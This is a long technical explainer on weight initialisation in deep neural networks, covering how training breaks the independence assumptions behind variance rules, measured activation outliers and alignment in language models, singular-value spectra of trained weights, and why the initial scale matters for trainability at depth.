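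An update computed from one example also affects the others. For a second input x′ of the same length, the pre-activation changes by −ηδ x·x′, which is the change for the first input multiplied by the cosine similarity of the two. Between unrelated inputs with mean zero and 1,024 components, the similarity is about 0.03 in either direction, but ten ReLU layers raise it to about 0.87 in a very wide network. At that depth, an update that changes the pre-activation for its own example by one standard deviation changes it for an unrelated example by about 0.87 standard deviations. Gradient descent averages the updates from all the examples in a batch. Updates from similar inputs reinforce one another if their values of δ have the same sign and partly cancel if the signs differ.

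The first update can be larger than the initial weights. Yang and colleagues recorded the first ten training steps of deep ReLU networks with batch normalisation, in which gradients grow exponentially on the backward pass. All layers started with the same weight norm, but after one step the norms differed exponentially from layer to layer because the first gradient updates were much larger than the random initial values. The next gradients were much smaller, since under batch normalisation larger weights produce proportionally smaller gradients. After a single step, the variance chosen at initialisation no longer described the weights in the layers with the largest first gradients.

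### The weights acquire a mean

ReLU activations are zero or positive. For a single example, the update −ηδx therefore lowers all of a neuron's incoming weights if δ is positive and raises them all if δ is negative, except that weights whose input is zero don't change. Tanh activations have both signs, so an update raises some weights and lowers others, and their mean barely changes.

A small mean has a large effect because it multiplies the sum of the inputs. Take a layer with 1,000 ReLU inputs whose mean is 0.4 and whose mean square is 0.5. The He rule gives the weights a variance of 2/1,000, or a standard deviation of 0.045, and predicts a pre-activation variance of

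1,000 × 0.002 × 0.5 = 1

Now let the weights of one neuron drift to a mean of 0.005, a ninth of their standard deviation. The drift adds

0.005 × 1,000 × 0.4 = 2

to the pre-activation. The squared mean is 4, which is four times the predicted variance, and the total mean square is 5 instead of 1. Yet the weights' own mean square has risen by only about 1%. A mean half as large, 0.0025, would already contribute as much as the predicted variance.

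Ordinary updates can produce such a drift. An aligned update in this layer must equal x/500 to move the pre-activation by one standard deviation, since ‖x‖² is 500. This update changes the mean weight by 0.4/500, or 0.0008, so six updates in the same direction produce a drift of about 0.005. The drift of the mean is therefore part of the alignment with the input. About 32% of the squared length of each single-example update comes from a shift common to all the weights, and the rest comes from changes in the weights relative to one another.

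Averaging over a batch reduces the drift when δ has different signs for different examples, but early in training the signs can agree. Untrained ReLU classifiers tend to favour some classes, and the output neuron of a favoured class has too high an output for most examples. The updates from these examples all lower the weights into that neuron.

A histogram of all the weights in a layer can hide the drift. If half the neurons have a mean weight of 0.005 and half have a mean of −0.005, the mean over the layer is zero, but the squares of the pre-activations are just as large as if all the means had the same sign. ReLU passes on nearly all of the signal from one half and almost none from the other, as in deep untrained networks. The factor of 2 in the He rule is therefore still correct, but the mean square of the pre-activations is five times too large.

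Biases also move from their initial value of zero at the first step, but their direct effect is small. If weights and biases use the same learning rate, the bias update, −ηδ, changes the pre-activation by 1/500 as much as the weight update does in this layer.

### The gradient independence assumption

The backward half of the derivation relies on the gradient independence assumption. In Yang and colleagues' version, whenever the backward pass would multiply by the transpose of a weight matrix (the matrix with rows and columns exchanged), the calculation uses a fresh random matrix with the same distribution instead.

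Mean-field theory, which describes the layers of a wide random network by normal distributions with matching means and variances, relies on the same assumption for gradients. *Deep Information Propagation* (Schoenholz, Gilmer and colleagues, 2016) follows signals forward without it, since independent weights with mean zero guarantee pre-activations with mean zero. For gradients, the paper adds the assumption as a further approximation and extends the backward condition to other activation functions. In layers of equal width, gradients keep their size if n Var(w) E[f′(s)²] = 1, where f′ is the slope of the activation function.

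The assumption works well for untrained networks. Schoenholz and colleagues used the theory to calculate how far signals travel through a random network, and found that networks could be trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10 only if their depth did not greatly exceed this distance. Yang and colleagues report that a later proof justified the assumption for such averages in fully connected, residual and convolutional networks. The proof does not cover batch normalisation, whose derivative has a singularity at zero, but Yang and colleagues' simulations of batch-normalised networks also agreed with the assumption.

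Yao, Wu and Gao, in *Feature Learning Dynamics in Infinite-Depth Neural Networks*, calculate how large the assumption's error is before training. They separate the part of a weight matrix that the forward pass has fixed from the part that is still random. Multiplying an input x by an n-by-n matrix W fixes how W acts in the direction of x. In the other n − 1 directions, W is still as random as a fresh draw. When the backward pass multiplies a gradient by the transpose of W, the component of the result along x therefore depends on the forward pass, while the components in all other directions are independent random numbers. One direction out of n matters little in a wide layer. For a residual network with a smooth activation function, they prove that the mean-square error of the assumption is at most a constant divided by n for each neuron, and that the constant does not grow with depth.

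### What one step changes

Their network is residual, which means that each layer adds its output to a running signal h instead of replacing it:

h_ℓ = h_{ℓ−1} + W_ℓ f(h_{ℓ−1}) / √(Ln)

Here L is the number of layers, and the entries of each matrix start with variance 1. The factor 1/√L is part of depth-μP, which *Tensor Programs VI* (2023) introduced to extend μP to depth. The factor makes each layer's random contribution small enough that all L of them add up to a signal of moderate size.

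Consider the second forward pass, after one step of gradient descent. The layers below W_ℓ have changed their outputs along their own back-propagated gradients, so the signal that enters layer ℓ now contains a multiple of those gradients. But the gradients had come down through layer ℓ, where backpropagation multiplied them by the transpose of W_ℓ. When the forward pass multiplies the new signal by W_ℓ, it therefore produces a term with

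W_ℓ W_ℓᵀ g_ℓ / n

in which g_ℓ is the gradient at the output of layer ℓ. For each neuron, this contains the neuron's own gradient times the average of n squared weights. That average is 1 at every width. With an independent matrix in the backward pass, the average would be over products of unrelated weights, and it would tend to zero as the layer widened.

The initial error disappears in an infinitely wide network, but this coupling remains, so width alone cannot restore the gradient independence assumption once the features have started to change.

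An earlier paper, *Self-Consistent Dynamical Field Theory of Kernel Evolution in Wide Neural Networks* (Bordelon and Pehlevan, 2022), already included this effect in its theory. It uses dynamical mean-field theory, a method from statistical physics that replaces the many neurons of a layer with one representative neuron subject to random signals. In the paper's equations, a pre-activation during training has three parts: a random part from the initial weights, the accumulated effect of the updates, and a response term. The response term measures how much a layer's activations depend on the random part of earlier backward signals. The gradients have their own response term, and the gradient independence assumption amounts to setting both terms to zero.

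Bordelon and Pehlevan's theory has a parameter for the strength of feature learning, which is zero in the lazy regime. The assumption is accurate when this parameter is near zero or training has just begun, and fails as either the parameter or the training time increases. They tested it on a linear network with five hidden layers of 1,000 neurons each, trained on 100 examples. At a strength of 1, the loss predicted under the assumption differed from the actual loss, while the full theory stayed accurate over a wide range of strengths. Their derivation is not fully rigorous, but it gives the same description of training as the Tensor Programs approach.

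### Does depth restore independence?

Yao, Wu and Gao argue that the coupling term shrinks as depth L grows, though not as width grows. By their count, the update of the layer below contributes a factor of 1/L to this term, and the backward and forward passes through W_ℓ contribute 1/√L each. The coupling is therefore of order 1/L² per layer, while the direct effect of the updates is of order 1/L. Summed over L layers, the coupling is of order 1/L and the direct effect is of order 1. In a network of 100 layers, the coupling would be about a hundredth of the direct effect.

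On this basis they define neural feature dynamics, a set of equations for an infinitely wide and deep network in which the backward pass uses an independent copy of the initial weights. The equations still include how training changes the features and gradients. They prove that real training converges to these dynamics as first the width and then the depth goes to infinity.

They also compared the two kinds of training on CIFAR-10. In standard training, the backward pass reused the forward weights. In the decoupled version, it used separate weights, which started as an independent copy of the initial weights and received the same updates as the forward weights. The networks had 2 to 16 layers of 128 neurons each.

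| Network | Standard and decoupled loss curves | Effect of more layers |
|---|---|---|
| Plain, without skip connections | Stayed apart | Gradients vanished and training made little progress |
| Residual with μP | Agreed poorly | Eventually overfitted, for example at 16 layers |
| Residual with depth-μP | Agreed closely, even at moderate depth | Training and test loss both improved |

Widening the layers to 256 neurons made the first two kinds of network more stable, but their curves still did not match. Under depth-μP, widening made the curves agree even more closely.

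The count of powers of L, however, includes only the update of the layer directly below. In a residual network, the running signal carries the updates of all lower layers, and the gradients for those updates passed back through W_ℓ. Together, these up to L contributions raise the coupling from 1/L² to 1/L per layer, the same order as the direct effect, and it no longer fades with depth. This agrees with the earlier theory. *Depthwise Hyperparameter Transfer in Residual Networks* (2023) sums the response terms over all earlier layers, and *Deep Linear Network Training Dynamics from Random Initialization* (2025) finds that the response functions survive in the limit of infinite depth.

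The first training step allows an exact check. For a small learning rate, a step changes the network's output by the inner product of the step and the output's gradient. In real training the two are parallel, so the inner product is proportional to the squared length of the gradient. With decoupled weights they are not parallel, and the change is smaller. Take the linear version of the network, f(s) = s, and consider only the weights of the input layer. On the way down, each layer multiplies the gradient's mean square by 1 + 1/L, and after L layers the factor is

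(1 + 1/L)^L

This factor equals 2.25 for 2 layers and 2.64 for 16, and approaches 2.72 as depth increases. In the decoupled version, the real gradient and its substitute share only the part that came through the skip connections without passing through any weights, so their inner product corresponds to a factor of 1 at every depth. The gap between the two factors therefore widens slightly as layers are added.

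For an input of mean square 1, in the limit of infinite width and depth, the contributions of all the layers together make a small real step change the linear network's output 1.5 times as much as a decoupled step. For a ReLU network, the ratio is 1.25. The linear result conflicts with the convergence theorem, because the linear network meets the theorem's conditions on the activation function. The results on the error at initialisation and on the coupling that remains at infinite width do not depend on the disputed count.

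The CIFAR-10 curves are compatible with a persistent but moderate coupling, because a 25% difference in the effect of a step would be hard to see in loss curves on logarithmic axes. It also makes sense that depth-μP agreed better than μP. Without the factor 1/√L, each ReLU layer multiplies the gradient's mean square by 1.5, which comes to about 660 over 16 layers, while the part that the real and decoupled gradients share stays at 1. With the factor, the mean square grows only 1.6-fold, so most of the gradient is common to both. In a plain network, which has no skip connections, the two gradients have almost nothing in common below the top layers at the start. A bounded coupling does not explain why the curves moved closer together as depth increased, though this comparison relies on how the curves look, not on a measured distance between them.

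The theorem covers only training on one example at a time for a fixed number of steps, with ordinary gradient descent and residual blocks that contain a single layer. *Tensor Programs VI* found depth-μP viable for such blocks but not for deeper ones, and transformers, the architecture of most language models, have deeper blocks. The theorem also assumes that the features and gradients from different training steps never become linearly dependent. Yao, Wu and Gao found that this held in networks with four hidden layers at widths from 512 to 4,096, but it came close to failing at 512. The networks in their comparison of standard and decoupled training were narrower than that.

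They leave open whether the coupling helps or harms learning. It helps at least in the first step, because reusing the weights makes the update parallel to the true gradient, and no other update of the same length changes the output as much.

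## How far from the assumptions are trained networks when measured?

The examples so far used update sizes chosen for convenience. How far a real network departs from the assumptions depends on its architecture, optimiser and length of training, and can only be determined by measurement. In trained networks, measured activations depart far from the assumptions, and so does the way weights line up with their inputs. The weight matrices themselves change much less, and mostly in a few directions.

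### Saturating layers and reversing gradients

Glorot and Bengio recorded activations and gradients throughout training in networks with up to five hidden layers of 1,000 neurons. They measured the activations on a fixed set of 300 test images. The recordings described here come from their synthetic shape-recognition task and, except where noted, from networks initialised with the old heuristic.

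The worst case was the sigmoid, 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), an S-shaped function between 0 and 1. It never fitted the derivation, because its output at zero is 0.5 and its slope there is 1/4. In a network with four hidden layers, the activations of the top hidden layer fell to almost 0 at the very start of training. The sigmoid is nearly flat there, a condition known as saturation, so the layer passed almost no gradient to the layers below. Around epoch 100, the top layer began to recover and the first layer began to saturate. A network with five hidden layers never recovered. Its test error was 82.61%, compared with 89% for random guessing among nine equally common classes.

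Glorot and Bengio's proposed explanation is that the output layer's biases learn quickly, while the top hidden layer's activations at first carry little information about the correct class, so gradient descent reduces the activations' influence by pushing them towards 0. Gradients still pass through a tanh unit there because its curve is steepest at 0, but little gradient passes through a sigmoid unit because its curve is flat where its output is near 0.

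Tanh networks avoided this collapse, but their layers saturated one after another, starting with the first. Glorot and Bengio could not explain the order. By the end of training, activations clustered near −1, near 1 or around 0, with heavy saturation in the lower layers. The slope of tanh is about 0.10 at an activation of 0.95, whereas the derivation assumes a slope of 1. The softsign function, s/(1 + |s|), approaches its limits more slowly than tanh. Networks that used it saturated less, and their layers saturated together. Tanh networks initialised with the Glorot rule behaved more like softsign networks.

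The gradients also departed from the calculation during training. Under the old heuristic, back-propagated gradients at first shrank from the upper layers to the lower ones, as the formula predicts, but this trend reversed very quickly. The weight gradients started at roughly the same size in every layer, then became larger in the lower layers than in the upper ones. Under the Glorot rule, their sizes stayed more even across layers.

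### Activations that share a mean

Modern language models depart from the assumptions in a different way. In *The Curse and Blessing of Mean Bias in FP4-Quantized LLM Training*, Cao, Huang and colleagues (2026) tracked the activations of Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, while it trained on 100 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). At each layer, they averaged the activation vectors over all tokens and divided the length of this average by the root-mean-square length of the vectors. The square of this ratio is the share of the activations' mean square that comes from the average vector. This share rises with depth in untrained ReLU networks, and in Qwen3-0.6B it generally rose with training, most clearly in the early and middle layers.

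The shared mean was also the strongest single pattern in the activations. After 170,000 steps, its cosine similarity with the direction that carries most of the activations' squared length approached 0.99 in the deepest layer. Cao and colleagues found that the mean contributed almost nothing to the largest 0.1% of entries in deep layers early in training, but accounted for about 95% of the square of a typical one late in training. Once they subtracted the mean, the remaining values were close to normally distributed. Gradients at the layers' outputs had a much weaker mean.

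A non-zero mean in the inputs matters in a trained network because the weights can align with the direction the inputs share, which enlarges the signal for every token at once. The mean would be harmless if the weights were still independent of the inputs.

### A few enormous activations

Some activations are far larger than any variance formula would predict. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) describes a handful of coordinates that are hundreds or thousands of times the typical size, occur at a single token position and hardly change between inputs. *Systematic Outliers in Large Language Models* (2025) finds them in a few fixed coordinates, on the first token of a text and on tokens with little meaning, such as full stops.

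Chen, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models*, ran about 19.5 million tokens of text through 27 openly available models. They checked 24 of the models for massive activations, using an established test that counts an activation as massive if its magnitude exceeds 100 and is more than 1,000 times the median magnitude in the same token's vector. Twenty had at least one. The table gives values from one representative layer of each of six models.

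| Model | Largest activation | Median magnitude in the same vector | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 956 | 3.42 | 280 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 1,512 | 0.578 | 2,600 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 13,248 | 5.00 | 2,600 |
| Qwen3-32B | 35,328 | 12.4 | 2,800 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 43,008 | 5.94 | 7,200 |
| Gemma-3-27B-it | 696,320 | 31.2 | 22,000 |

An entry of 13,248 adds as much to the sum of squares as about seven million entries of 5, and a layer has only a few thousand entries. For a token with such an entry, the mean square that the initialisation rules are meant to control therefore reflects one or a few entries and gives almost no information about the rest.

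The largest activations can keep growing late in training. Across checkpoints of Ling-mini, the peak rose from 7,648 after 5 trillion tokens to 10,240 after 20 trillion. Peaks can also differ widely between models of similar total size. Qwen3-32B's is 23 times that of Qwen3-30B-A3B, which uses only some of its weights for each token. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) found maxima of only 30 to 40 in Llama-3-8B and OLMo-1124-7B, although such figures depend on which tokens a study includes. It also found that in models with large outliers, one or two directions account for 50% to 90% of the variance of the activations, while models without them need hundreds of directions to account for a similar share.

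The optimiser also affects whether training produces massive activations, which are common but not inevitable. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* cites a model with 1.4 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens, that lacks the usual outliers. Its developers replaced Adam, the common optimiser that adapts the step size for each weight, with one chosen to avoid favouring individual coordinates.

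### Alignment as an exponent

The rules depend most heavily on the weights being independent of their inputs. Everett, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Exponents Across Parameterizations and Optimizers*, measured how far this fails with a quantity they call the log alignment ratio. For a layer with n inputs, weight matrix W and input vector z, it is

A = logₙ [ rms(Wz) / (rms(W) rms(z)) ]

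where rms is the root mean square of the entries. If weights and inputs are independent, the ratio in brackets is about √n and A is 0.5. If every neuron's weights point exactly along the input, the ratio is n and A is 1.

Small differences in the exponent correspond to large differences in the signal. The next table translates them for a layer with 4,096 inputs.

| Exponent A | Output size relative to independent weights of the same size | Mean square relative to the variance formula |
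|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.6 | 2.3 | 5.3 |
| 0.7 | 5.3 | 28 |
| 0.8 | 12 | 147 |
| 0.9 | 28 | 776 |
| 1.0 | 64 | 4,096 |

Everett and colleagues trained eight-block transformers for 50,000 steps on C4, a large collection of web text. They compared three optimisers and four parameterisations, including the standard parameterisation and μP. A parameterisation is a scheme for scaling initial weights, multipliers and learning rates with width. Their most detailed results are for models with 1.9 billion parameters and a width of 4,096, trained with Adam.

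The exponent started at 0.5 in every case, as independence predicts, then changed throughout training in ways that depended on the layer and the parameterisation. In the MLP layers, the fully connected layers inside each block, it stayed below about 0.8. In the output layer it peaked above 0.9 under μP and the related mean-field parameterisation, but only between 0.7 and 0.8 under the other two. Everett and colleagues suggest that the peak is higher under μP and mean-field scaling because the output weights start so small that the first updates, which are highly aligned with the data, outweigh them. They think the exponent falls again because the sum of the accumulated updates is less aligned than each update was. Plain gradient descent gave unstable curves with little alignment.

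Everett and colleagues call the exponents in the MLP layers moderate, which is accurate on a scale from 0.5 to 1. But they imply large errors in the variance formula, since at an exponent of 0.7 the mean square is already 28 times the predicted value.

Their measure uses the whole weight matrix, which combines the initial weights with the changes from training. This makes a moderate exponent hard to interpret. For example, suppose a layer has 4,096 inputs, and training adds to its random weights an update one tenth their size that points exactly along the input. The random weights contribute 64 to the ratio and the update contributes 410, which together give an exponent of 0.72. The exponent is well below 1 because the update is small, even though it is perfectly aligned.

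Haas, Bordt and colleagues (2025), in *On the Surprising Effectiveness of Large Learning Rates under Standard Width Scaling*, separated the two parts. With W₀ for the initial weights and ΔW for the accumulated updates, the change in a layer's pre-activations is

Δh = ΔW x + W₀ Δx

The first term comes from the layer's own updates and the second from changes in the layers below. For the first term, Haas and colleagues divided the size of ΔW x by the largest value it could have for any input of the same length. If updates and inputs were unrelated, this fraction would fall as 1/√n, where n is the width. In transformers trained with a version of Adam, the fraction declined during training but hardly depended on width, even after about 2,000 batches. They conclude that the updates stay aligned with the inputs roughly as the theory of infinitely wide networks predicts.

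The two studies are compatible because Everett and colleagues measured the size of the total signal, while Haas and colleagues measured the direction of the updates. How long the alignment lasts is less settled. *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer* (2025) finds that μP's alignment assumption holds only briefly at the start of training.

### The spectrum of a random matrix

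The remaining assumption is that the weights are independent of one another. Testing this weight by weight is impractical because a matrix can have millions of entries, but independent weights produce a clear pattern in the matrix's singular values. These are the factors by which the matrix stretches each of a set of perpendicular input directions, and the full list of them is the matrix's spectrum.

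Take a large matrix with m rows and n columns, where m is at most n, and fill it with independent numbers of mean zero and variance 1/n. The Marchenko–Pastur law says that its singular values s lie between the edges

s₋ = 1 − √(m/n) and s₊ = 1 + √(m/n)

and have the density

p(s) = (n/m) √((s₊² − s²)(s² − s₋²)) / (πs)

The singular values run from 0 to 2 for a square matrix and from 0.5 to 1.5 for a 1,024-by-4,096 matrix. A different variance only rescales them. The values between these edges form the bulk. A singular value clearly above the upper edge means that the weights are not independent.

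The reverse does not hold, because a weak pattern can be hidden in the bulk. Nishikawa, Shimizu and Hashiguchi (2025) state in *Evaluating Singular Value Thresholds for DNN Weight Matrices* that a pattern unrelated to the random part becomes detectable only if its own singular value exceeds (m/n)^¼ in these units, which is 1 for a square matrix. In the earlier example of a layer with 1,024 inputs, an update 1/32 the size of the weights moved each pre-activation by a standard deviation. If that layer also has 1,024 outputs, its squared weights sum to 1,024, so the whole matrix has length 32 and the update has length 1. Since the update points in a single direction, its singular value is also 1. This does not exceed the threshold, so the update can't be detected in the spectrum even though it doubles the mean square of the pre-activations.

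### Outlying values and heavy tails

Martin and Mahoney compared trained matrices with this law in work published in 2019 and 2021. *SETOL* (2025) describes the first stages of their scheme. A matrix without correlations between its entries shows only the bulk. Some correlation adds a few large outlying values, called spikes, but leaves the bulk intact. In well-trained networks, a heavy tail can replace the bulk, and the number of squared singular values of size λ then falls as λ^(−α). *Diffract* (2026) gives values of α between 1.5 and 5 for such networks. Smaller values mean heavier tails and stronger correlations.

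How far a matrix moves along this sequence depends on how it was trained. *Models of Heavy-Tailed Mechanistic Universality* (2025) trained a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 with different batch sizes and examined its first fully connected layer (3,072 inputs, 1,000 outputs). With batches of 1,000 examples, the trained spectrum still resembled that of a random matrix. Smaller batches produced spikes and then a heavy tail, and with batches of 5, many singular values fell to almost zero. *HTMuon* (2026) compared two optimisers on language models with 60 and 135 million parameters. Muon, which evens out the singular values of each update, left lighter tails in the weights than its variant COSMOS did.

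Nishikawa and colleagues counted the outlying values directly. They initialised their networks with the Glorot rule and trained them for 30 passes through the data with plain stochastic gradient descent. The table shows results for some of the layers.

| Layer | Singular values | Above the random edge, MNIST | Above the random edge, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected network, layer 1 | 1,024 | 51 (5%) | 226 (22%) |
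| Fully connected network, layer 2 | 512 | 20 (4%) | 95 (19%) |
| AlexNet, third convolutional layer | 576 | 42 (7%) | 85 (15%) |
| AlexNet, first fully connected layer | 1,024 | 10 (1%) | 10 (1%) |
| AlexNet, second fully connected layer | 4,096 | 11 (0.3%) | 10 (0.2%) |

Most layers had more outlying values after training on the harder dataset. In AlexNet's large fully connected layers, the number of outlying values is close to ten, the number of classes in both datasets. A statistical test rejected a heavy tail in all of AlexNet's fully connected layers on CIFAR-10. But Nishikawa and colleagues had chosen three kinds of network for which an earlier study had rejected a heavy tail, so the result is weak evidence about larger models.

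In language models, how closely the weights fit the Marchenko–Pastur law depends on the type of matrix. *Small Singular Values Matter* (Staats, Thamm and Rosenow, 2024) compared the spectra of BERT, Pythia-410M and Llama-3.1-8B with the law. The query matrices, which help determine which tokens a transformer draws information from, had many outlying singular values in all three models. The attention-output matrices, which process the information gathered, stayed much closer to the law. In Pythia, a late block had far more large outliers than an early one. Some matrices also had singular values below the law's lower edge. These small values mattered to performance, since removing the smallest tenth of the values from Pythia's up- and down-projection matrices did more harm than removing a tenth from the middle.

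Staats and colleagues also tested whether the outlying directions are related to the data. For each input direction of a weight matrix, they computed the largest cosine similarity with any of the main directions in which the layer's inputs vary. In one BERT matrix with 768 inputs, this similarity exceeded 0.5 for outlying directions and was much lower for those in the bulk. For a random direction it would be about 0.12. They also followed one block of Pythia through training and found no overlap at the start, but clear overlap in every type of matrix after 1,000 updates. The overlap later disappeared in the attention-output matrix and grew in the query, key and value matrices. The outlying values are therefore further evidence of alignment between weights and inputs.

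A few directions are enough to change what a layer does. Suppose a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix has weights of variance 1/4,096, so that its squared singular values add up to about 4,096. Adding one singular value of 10 raises that sum by only 2.4%, but an input along its direction comes out ten times as long, with a mean square 100 times what the variance formula gives. *Metis* (2025) found this kind of concentration in a LLaMA-3 model with 8 billion parameters, trained on 100 billion tokens. The singular directions that dominated the spectrum made up 0.63% of the total for the weights (about 26 out of 4,096), 3.15% for the activations and 2.91% for the gradients. These percentages depend on the cutoff for counting a direction as dominant, which *Metis* placed where the curve of ordered singular values bends most sharply.

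### How much still looks random

Most of a typical trained weight matrix still looks random, judged by the number of singular values that fall below the random edge, the largest value expected from a purely random matrix. In the fully connected network of Nishikawa and colleagues, between 78% and 97% of each layer's singular values stayed below this edge, and in AlexNet's largest layer more than 99% did. Such studies usually fit the variance to the trained matrix, so these figures describe the shape of the bulk of singular values, not its scale. Heavy-tailed matrices have no clean bulk to count. The percentages are upper limits on the random part, because a pattern with singular values below the edge would be counted as random.

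*From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) tested whether the directions one layer stretches most are those to which the next layer responds most. It found a weak match among the strongest directions shortly after training began, which then became more diffuse. The assumption that layers are independent of each other thus holds better than the assumption that a layer is independent of its inputs. *The Stability of Singular Distribution* (2026) found that in GPT-2 and LLaMA models the shape of the singular value spectrum comes close to its final form early, when the individual weights are still far from their final values. However, the cosine similarity it used to compare spectra is a lenient measure, because even a list of identical singular values has a similarity of 0.85 with the spectrum of a random square matrix.

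The signs of the weights look the most random of all. In *Sign Lock-In*, Sakai and Ichikawa (2026) replaced every weight with +1 or −1 according to its sign in three types of trained model: an image model built from fully connected layers, a convolutional network and a language model with 1.1 billion parameters. The spectra of the resulting matrices were almost indistinguishable from those of random ±1 matrices, and the signs were nearly impossible to compress. The magnitudes had much more structure. In a transformer they trained from scratch, the share of weights whose sign differed from the initial one typically stayed well below one half, the share expected if training had scrambled the signs. Most of the randomness in the signs therefore comes from initialisation.

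A layer whose weights have random signs can still behave differently from a random layer. The update that doubled the mean square in the 1,024-by-1,024 layer changes a typical weight by at most a few per cent of its size and would flip fewer than 1% of the signs.

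## Why does the right scale at the first step help training?

Training breaks the assumptions within a few steps, so the simplest explanation of the rules' success is that the assumptions only need to hold at the start. Gradient descent can improve a layer only if its gradient is large enough to move the weights and differs between examples that need different answers. A good starting variance gives every layer such a gradient. Once the weights have begun to fit the data, learning no longer depends on the variance calculation, and the assumptions can fail without much harm.

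### Errors multiply with depth

A wrong initial variance does so much damage because the same formula sets the weights of every layer, so every layer repeats the error. If each layer multiplies the variance of the signal by β, then L layers multiply it by β^L. With β = 1/2, as in a ReLU network initialised without the factor of 2, about one billionth of the variance remains after 30 layers. The gradient of a weight contains the factors of all the other layers, so the top layers learn as slowly as the bottom ones.

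Deep networks therefore need a much more accurate variance than shallow ones. Suppose a network can still train if the variance of its output is wrong by a factor of 100. The table shows how large an error each layer can have.

| Layers | Largest tolerable error in each layer's factor |
|---|---|
| 5 | 2.5 times |
| 10 | 1.6 times |
| 30 | 1.17 times |
| 100 | 1.05 times |

Errors that vary at random between layers do less harm because they partly cancel. If each of 30 layers randomly made the variance too high or too low by a factor of 1.17, the output variance would typically be wrong by a factor of a little over 2, rather than the roughly 100 that would result if all the errors were in the same direction.

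Kaiming He and colleagues tested the effect of depth in 2015 by training ReLU networks on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They compared their rule with the linear rule, Var(w) = 1/n, which they called Xavier. In a ReLU network, the linear rule shrinks the signal by an extra factor of √2 at each layer.

| Layers | Signal size under the linear rule, relative to the He rule | Linear rule | He rule |
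|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1/128 | 33.90% error | 33.82% error |
| 22 | 1/2,048 | Trained | Trained, with the error falling earlier |
| 30 | 1/32,768 | Stalled, with vanishing gradients | Trained, 38.56% error |

At 14 layers, the two rules gave almost the same accuracy. At 30 layers, only the network initialised with the He rule trained, though it was less accurate than the 14-layer one. The choice of rule thus determined whether the deeper network trained, but He and colleagues saw no clear effect on accuracy when both rules worked.

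The same arithmetic is consistent with an earlier problem. Many convolutional networks of the time started with weights that had a fixed standard deviation of 0.01, and some of the deeper ones stalled. He and colleagues calculated that in one design with ten convolutional layers, this value would make the gradient at the second layer 17,000 times smaller than under their rule. A shrinkage of 2,000 times had only delayed training in the 22-layer network.

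### How deep a signal can travel

A gradient of the right size is useless if it is the same for every example, as it nearly is once the signals of different inputs have merged. Schoenholz and colleagues calculated how many layers two inputs can pass through before this happens. They considered wide networks with weights of variance σ_w²/n and biases of variance σ_b². Each layer multiplies a small squared distance between two signals by

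χ = σ_w² E[f′(s)²]

and it multiplies the mean square of the gradient by the same χ. If χ is below 1, the signals of different inputs merge and gradients vanish. Schoenholz and colleagues call this the ordered phase. If χ is above 1, in the chaotic phase, gradients explode and even very similar inputs drift apart, until the similarity of two signals no longer depends on that of the inputs. The boundary, χ = 1, is the edge of chaos.

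In the ordered phase, the squared distance after ℓ layers is proportional to χ^ℓ, or e^(−ℓ/ξ), with the depth scale

ξ = 1 / ln(1/χ)

The depth scale is 1.4 layers for χ = 0.5, 9.5 layers for χ = 0.9 and 50 layers for χ = 0.98. At the edge of chaos it is infinite. The chaotic phase has a similar scale, which is also infinite at the edge.

Schoenholz and colleagues then trained tanh networks of 10 to 300 layers on MNIST and CIFAR-10, with σ_w² between 1 and 4. The networks learned if their depth was below about 6ξ. This limit held for both datasets, for two optimisers and for runs of 200 to 14,000 steps. This strongly supports the first-step account, because a calculation about untrained networks predicted which ones would train.

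Schoenholz and colleagues did not explain why the limit should be six depth scales. A rough calculation in the lazy regime suggests a reason. If two examples have gradients of equal length and cosine similarity ρ, gradient descent corrects the part of the error they share at a rate proportional to 1 + ρ, and the part that differs at a rate proportional to 1 − ρ. The faster rate limits the learning rate, so the difference takes about 2/(1 − ρ) steps to learn. If 1 − ρ falls with depth L as e^(−L/ξ), this is about 40 steps at L = 3ξ, 800 at 6ξ and 16,000 at 9ξ. These numbers are in the right range for the runs in question. But the calculation implies that the limit should rise by 2.3ξ for every tenfold increase in training time, and Schoenholz and colleagues saw no obvious dependence on training time.

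On the edge of chaos, learning to tell inputs apart does not keep getting slower as networks get deeper. *Disentangling Trainability and Generalization in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) derives the ratio between the fastest and slowest rates at which very deep networks learn when initialised this way. For m training examples, the ratio approaches (m + 2)/2 as depth increases.

Dropout, which sets randomly chosen activations to zero during training, can separate the size of gradients from their content. Near where the edge of chaos would be without dropout, it leaves the size of gradients stable but makes even identical inputs produce different signals, so ξ becomes finite. Dropping only 1% of activations limited the trainable depth to about 100 layers, and ξ predicted the limit at each dropout rate that Schoenholz and colleagues tried. Gradients therefore need to be consistent for similar inputs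 as well as large enough.

Their theory does not cover ReLU networks, in which scale and similarity are separate. If the biases are zero, multiplying all the weights by a positive constant changes the length of every signal but not the angle between any two. He and colleagues' comparison therefore changed only the scale, and their 22-layer network trained even though the linear rule made its signals about 2,000 times smaller. By contrast, the typical gradient in the ordered tanh networks is still 5% of its original size at a depth of 6ξ. Loss of scale alone therefore seems to harm training less than loss of the differences between inputs, although He and colleagues also trained for far longer.

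### Where on the edge to start

For tanh networks, the edge of chaos is a line in the plane of weight and bias variances. In *Criticality versus uniformity in deep neural networks* (2023), Bukva, de Gier and colleagues trained networks with 100 layers of 784 neurons, initialised at points along this line. At a typical learning rate, accuracy on MNIST stayed level up to a weight variance σ_w² of about 2.5, then dropped because larger weights saturate tanh. Networks with 300 layers performed poorly everywhere away from the edge. The researchers conclude that starting on the edge is necessary but not sufficient for training very deep networks.

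The line begins at σ_w² = 1 and σ_b² = 0, which is the Glorot rule for layers of equal width. *Correlation flow governs learning at criticality* (Combette, Pustelnik and Venaille, 2026) shows that this is the only practical starting point from which the similarity of two inputs still affects the similarity of their signals after unlimited depth. Elsewhere on the edge, signals settle at a constant size, and the curve of tanh keeps compressing the differences between them. By Caesar's formula, the gap between two inputs (1 minus their correlation) tends to 1/(κℓ) after ℓ layers, however large it was at first. The compression rate κ is about 2q² when the signal's mean square q is small.

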